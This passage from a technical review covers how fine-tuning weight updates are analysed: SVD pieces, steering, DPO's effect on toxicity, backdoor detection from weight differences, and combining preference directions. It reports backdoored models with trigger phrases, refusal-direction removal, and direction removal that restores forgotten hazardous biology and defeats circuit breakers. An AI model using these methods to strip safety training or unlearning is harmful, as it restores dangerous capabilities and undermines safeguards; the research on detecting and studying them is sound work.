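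However, the weights alone aren't enough to determine which texts produce activations along v, so someone has to run the model to find out what v means. A large σ also doesn't guarantee a large effect. For the input (3, −2), the piece with σ = 0.3 shifts the output by 0.21, while the piece with σ = 0.1 shifts it by 0.35, because the input lies mostly along the second piece's v.

In a trained model, the layer's input usually changes too, because training has altered earlier layers:

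```
(W + ΔW)(x + Δx)  −  W·x   =   ΔW·x  +  W·Δx  +  ΔW·Δx
```

The SVD of ΔW completely describes only the first term. The second term can be just as large even if the layer's own weights haven't changed.

The strongest pieces may correspond to something training taught. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that plain gradient descent on a single repeated input produces a rank-one update whose v is that input. If the input is (1, 2), every step adds some output vector times the row (1, 2), so the sum of the steps is also an output vector times (1, 2). AdamW would also keep the rank at one, but it evens out the sizes of the entries, so v would point roughly along (1, 1). Real training uses many inputs, but a phrase that recurs in many examples may still dominate one piece.

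### Weight updates as activation shifts

Activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while a model runs, can reproduce a weight update's effect on a single input. Adding (0.45, −0.45) to the toy layer's output has the same effect as the update on the input (1, 2), but it also shifts the output for (1, −1), which the update leaves unchanged. To match a weight update in general, the added vector has to depend on the input.

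Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far the two can match in the kind of MLP that most current models use. This MLP has three matrices, W_g, W_u and W_d:

```
MLP(h)  =  W_d · m            m  =  φ(W_g·h) ⊙ (W_u·h)

small change to the weights:      ΔW_d·m  +  W_d · (change in m due to ΔW_g and ΔW_u)
small change Δh to the input:                W_d · (change in m due to Δh)
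```

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Shifting the MLP's input produces no term corresponding to ΔW_d·m, but shifting its output can supply it. The remaining terms have the same form as those from an input shift, but usually match only approximately, because a single Δh would have to reproduce the effects of both ΔW_g and ΔW_u on a hidden layer that is larger than the input.

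Adila and colleagues therefore apply the shift after the whole block, where it can also account for changes in attention. They learn two small matrices and replace h with h + W₂W₁h. At rank 1, the added term is again σ(v·h)u. On six reasoning and language benchmarks, this method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training about 0.04% as many numbers. Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned this way, had a win rate of 11.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.5% for full fine-tuning, a difference of about one standard error.

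These scores show that input-dependent shifts can match the performance of a weight update, but not that the two change the model in the same way, since models with equal scores can have very different parameters. The derivation also holds only for small changes, and the experiments cover SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, but not training on preference pairs.

One can also convert a steering rule into a change to the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into a set of rank-one edits. In each edit, u points along the desired behaviour, v picks out the relevant inputs, and a limited overall budget determines the strength. *WAQS* (2026) converts rules that multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant. It describes some older edits, such as removing a refusal direction from every matrix that writes to the token vectors, as independent of the input. Although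 such an edit is the same for every input, its effect depends on the input, because removing u from the output of W means adding −u(Wᵀu)ᵀ to W, a rank-one update that acts only on inputs for which W would have produced some u.

### Testing what a direction does

The way to find out whether a direction d causes a behaviour is to change the weights along it and run the model. If d has length 1 and p is the part of the update that lies along d, there are three versions of the test:

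```
add         θ_before  +  c·d
remove      θ_after   −  p
rescale     θ_after   +  (c − 1)·p
```

Adding d tests whether d is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing p tests whether the behaviour depends on p in the trained model. Rescaling should change the behaviour gradually as c goes from 0 to 1. Setting c above 1 extrapolates past the trained model, as ExPO does with a whole update.

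Each version of the model needs testing for both the target behaviour and general ability because, as the safety landscapes showed, a model that writes only gibberish can be mistaken for one that has lost only its safety training. If knowledge and mathematics scores hold steady while refusals disappear, general damage to the model is a much less likely explanation for the change.

The test also needs a random direction of equal norm for comparison. If a random change of the same length has the same effect, the effect is not specific to d. But this is a weak control, because almost any trained direction would have more effect than random noise of the same length. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, harmful fine-tuning removed Qwen's safety training, while random noise thousands of times longer than the fine-tuning update did little harm.

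A stricter control is an update from the same kind of training that doesn't teach the behaviour being tested, such as Altaf's DPO run with half the preferences swapped. One could also keep the update's singular values and replace its singular vectors with random ones. Removing a direction from the update needs a different control, because a random direction contains almost none of the update, so removing it has almost no effect. Qi and colleagues instead removed a random part of the update as large as the part they were testing.

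The step from *Tülu 3*'s SFT checkpoint to its DPO checkpoint would be a good update to study, because it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's chat score but lowered its safety score. Adding the strongest pieces of the update to the SFT checkpoint a few at a time would show whether the same pieces caused both changes.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to explain a preference update. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the training lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

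Every part of the model had a cosine above 0.99 with its original version. That alone says little, as the toy matrix showed earlier. But Lee and colleagues could also name some of the weights that had hardly moved. In an MLP, each hidden unit i compares the input with one vector, k_i, and writes another, w_i, in proportion to the result:

```
MLP(x)  =  Σ_i  m_i · w_i            m_i  =  φ(k_i · x)
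```

Some of the vectors w_i made swear words and insults more likely. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged, but their activations m_i fell. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model kept its ability to write toxic text, and that it learned many small changes in earlier layers that together steer the activations away from the inputs that trigger the toxic units.

Most of the w_i in those earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction to the resulting shift in activations. This happened because GPT-2's function φ gives inactive units a small negative activation instead of zero, which reverses the sign of their contribution, as in the last row of the first table. If w_i moves by −0.01 along some direction and m_i is −0.1, the unit contributes +0.001. If all 4,096 units in a layer did this, the total would be about 4. Someone who saw only a heat map of the weight changes, without the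 activations, would infer the wrong direction.

Lee and colleagues supported their account with interventions. Subtracting a toxicity direction from GPT-2's last layer reduced the toxicity score to 0.245. Multiplying the k_i of just seven toxic units by ten in the DPO model brought toxicity back to 0.458 without raising perplexity. The second result is good evidence that DPO left the toxic units intact. However, both interventions act on directions that the model had before DPO, so they don't test the DPO update itself. Scaling up seven random units would have been a useful comparison.

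Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study that shares one author with the first, found the explanation incomplete. They trained GPT-2 and three larger models with DPO, then gave the units of each original model their average activations from the DPO version. If quieter toxic units were the main cause, changing the 256 most toxic ones should have produced most of DPO's effect:

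| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic units changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All units that moved away from toxicity changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 units account for only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts spread over all the units. They sort the units that moved away from toxicity into four groups, according to whether w_i points towards toxicity or away from it and whether m_i is positive or negative. Changing all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

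The correction is convincing, but the evidence for the four groups is weaker. Between 52% and 58% of the units moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, while random shifts would give about 50%. Keeping only the random shifts that reduce toxicity would also produce a less toxic model, so the result in the third row follows partly from the selection. Yang and colleagues did measure general ability. Perplexity stayed about the same, but the overlap between the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real text fell (from 0.225 to 0.207 for Llama).

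### Finding backdoors in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan used the strongest directions in a weight update to detect what fine-tuning had taught a model, without access to its training data. For two matrices in each layer, the attention output W_o and the last MLP matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and took the 20 strongest output directions of the difference. While the model handled ordinary chats, a monitor recorded the highest and lowest cosine between the token vectors and each direction. It then flagged any chat that produced a cosine outside the recorded range.

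The monitor tracks u rather than v, so it detects what a layer has written but not what triggered it. Other layers can also write along u, which makes the signal less specific than the rank-one formula might suggest.

If a new chat is of the same kind as the n − 1 recorded ones, its value along a given direction has a 1/n chance of being the highest of all n and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Recording more chats makes the monitor more reliable, but each false alarm also widens the range of accepted values.

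The main test used models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered chats flagged | False alarms, ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three phrases together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of several phrases | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
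| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One phrase | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two phrases | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| PPO with poisoned data | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan give the range as 93 to 100%, which leaves out the LoRA model at 66.7%. They suspect that its trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary chats. When they trained a similar model with rarer trigger words, the monitor flagged twice as many prompts before the answer began. But it still flagged only 69.7% of chats overall, so common words don't explain most of the misses.

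The five PPO models are the closest to preference training, and in them the direction of a change mattered as well as its size. A simpler monitor that flagged chats where fine-tuning had moved the activations unusually far caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another. Ordinary safety training also moves the activations for harmful prompts, sometimes further than the backdoor does. A monitor that used the directions could distinguish the two causes, and it caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model. This required subtracting the original weights. Without that step, the monitor flagged only 7% of triggered chats in one of the five models, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

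Detection shows that a direction accompanies a behaviour, not that it causes it. For that, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the component along u from the activations whenever the monitor raised a flag. They tried this on models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or to break off harmful answers:

- Zephyr-RMU, trained to forget hazardous biology, had dropped from 63.7% to 31.2% on a test of that subject. Removing the flagged directions brought it back to 56.2%, once the researchers had made the monitor more sensitive and accepted false alarms on 8.5% of chats.
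- A model trained with "circuit breakers", which disrupt harmful answers, complied with 82% of harmful requests when the researchers combined the removal with a compliant opening sentence. The opening sentence alone had a success rate of zero.
- A model trained to forget Harry Potter mentioned the books again but attributed them to R. L. Stine.

The first two results are strong evidence that the directions matter, although a comparison with random directions is missing. General knowledge and mathematics scores hardly changed, but this mainly shows that the intervention was seldom active. The method removes a direction only after the monitor raises a flag, which happened on less than 1% of questions in the general knowledge test at the monitor's normal setting. Removing the same directions on every input would show whether general ability depends on them.

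Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown effects of training in the official chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million chats through each model, collected those with the most extreme cosines for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what the chats had in common. Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. When they gave the models 50 prompts where emojis would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Qwen therefore ranked first on both measures, but the number of emoji directions did not reflect the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

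This kind of audit depends on its prompts as much as an activation plot does. It can't find a backdoor if none of the million chats contains the trigger.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering, a method from 2025, starts with a behaviour and looks for its direction in parameter space. Its developers use a system prompt to make a model show a trait, such as flattering the user, and collect its answers to simple questions. They do the same for the opposite trait. Then they fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, without the system prompt, and subtract the results:

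```
w               =  θ₊ − θ₋
steered model   =  θ + c·w
monitoring      =  cosine( θ_t − θ_0 , w )
```

The subtraction cancels what both copies learned, such as the format of the answers. If the two updates are (0.3, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2), then their difference w is (0.4, 0), and only the difference between the traits remains. A positive c strengthens the trait and a negative c weakens it.

The developers compared weight steering with activation steering on questions unlike those used for training. Weight steering was better at reducing flattery, particularly when an answer's content had to change, not only its tone. When they steered a model towards "evil" behaviour, activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethics and led to more answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning.

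In another test, they trained a model never to refuse mathematics problems, then tried to restore its refusals using only examples of it refusing flagrantly harmful requests. The test questions were harmful requests worded like school mathematics. Weight steering restored refusals on these questions, but activation steering with the same data didn't. Mixing the refusal examples into the original training also generalised surprisingly well, so it isn't clear that weight steering was necessary.

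The same direction can be used to monitor training. If a checkpoint's update is (0.03, 0.04), its cosine with the toy w is 0.6, so the model has moved towards the trait. The developers applied this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. With a few exceptions, the cosine with an "evil" direction separated updates produced by such datasets from those produced by control datasets. This didn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaved. But the results compare the weights before and after whole runs, so they don't establish how early in training a warning would come.

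Of the methods in this section, this comes closest to the causal test in parameter space, because it adds and subtracts a direction and measures the behaviour. The developers also tried updates from single fine-tunes and steering through bias terms alone, but neither can replace a random direction of equal norm as a control. They checked side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. They also warn that the direction may capture only misbehaviour that people can recognise, because people chose the examples.

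### Adding two preferences together

The effects of two weight changes don't simply add. For example, the small network v · max(0, u·x) with u = v = 1 outputs 1 for the input x = 1. Raising either weight by 1 increases the output by 1, but raising both by 1 increases it by 3. Directions in parameter space therefore don't behave like independent controls, which makes it harder for developers to train one for each preference and mix them afterwards.

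Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoids this by training a linearised model, which replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the starting weights:

```
f(x; θ_0 + Δθ)   ≈   f(x; θ_0)  +  J(x)·Δθ
```

J(x) holds the slope of each output with respect to each weight. In the small network both slopes are 1, so the linearised version increases the output by 2 when both weights rise by 1. When both weights rise by 0.1, the linearised version's output of 1.2 is close to the network's actual output of 1.21.

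Erdogan's method, TS-DPO, runs DPO on such a model. It trained one direction for helpfulness and one for brevity on 6,000 preference pairs each, starting from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Erdogan then kept the full helpfulness direction and added increasing amounts of the brevity direction. The table gives the share of helpfulness pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the better answer:

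| Amount of the brevity direction | Ordinary DPO | TS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.8% | 78.5% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 79.2% |
| 3 | 44.7% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 44.9% | 73.9% |

With ordinary DPO, half of the brevity direction was enough to push accuracy below chance. With TS-DPO, accuracy fell slowly. Some of this difference is built in, because the outputs of a linearised model always add. The ordinary DPO runs also used higher learning rates, five times as high for helpfulness and twice as high for brevity, so linearisation may not be the only reason for the gap.

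A separate reward model scored the written answers, but those scores are hard to trust. The ordinary DPO model with no brevity direction should be the same in all three sweeps, yet its helpfulness scores were 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3. The brevity directions may also have learned little, since on their own they led the model to favour the right answer in only 39 to 40% of the brevity pairs.

Two weight updates can be nearly at right angles (a cosine near zero) without affecting behaviour independently. Erdogan found that the TS-DPO updates for helpfulness and brevity were nearly at right angles in most layers, and took this as a sign that TS-DPO separates the two preferences. But unrelated directions in a large space are nearly at right angles anyway. The ordinary DPO updates were too, and combining them still ruined the model's ability to recognise helpful answers.

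The sweep tests rescaling thoroughly, but it includes no random direction for comparison and no measure of general ability. Both would help to interpret the results at the largest scales. With five times the brevity direction, the verbosity score of ordinary DPO fell from 49.5 to 10, while the helpfulness score fell from 51 to 33. The model may have learned to be brief or become too damaged to write a proper answer.
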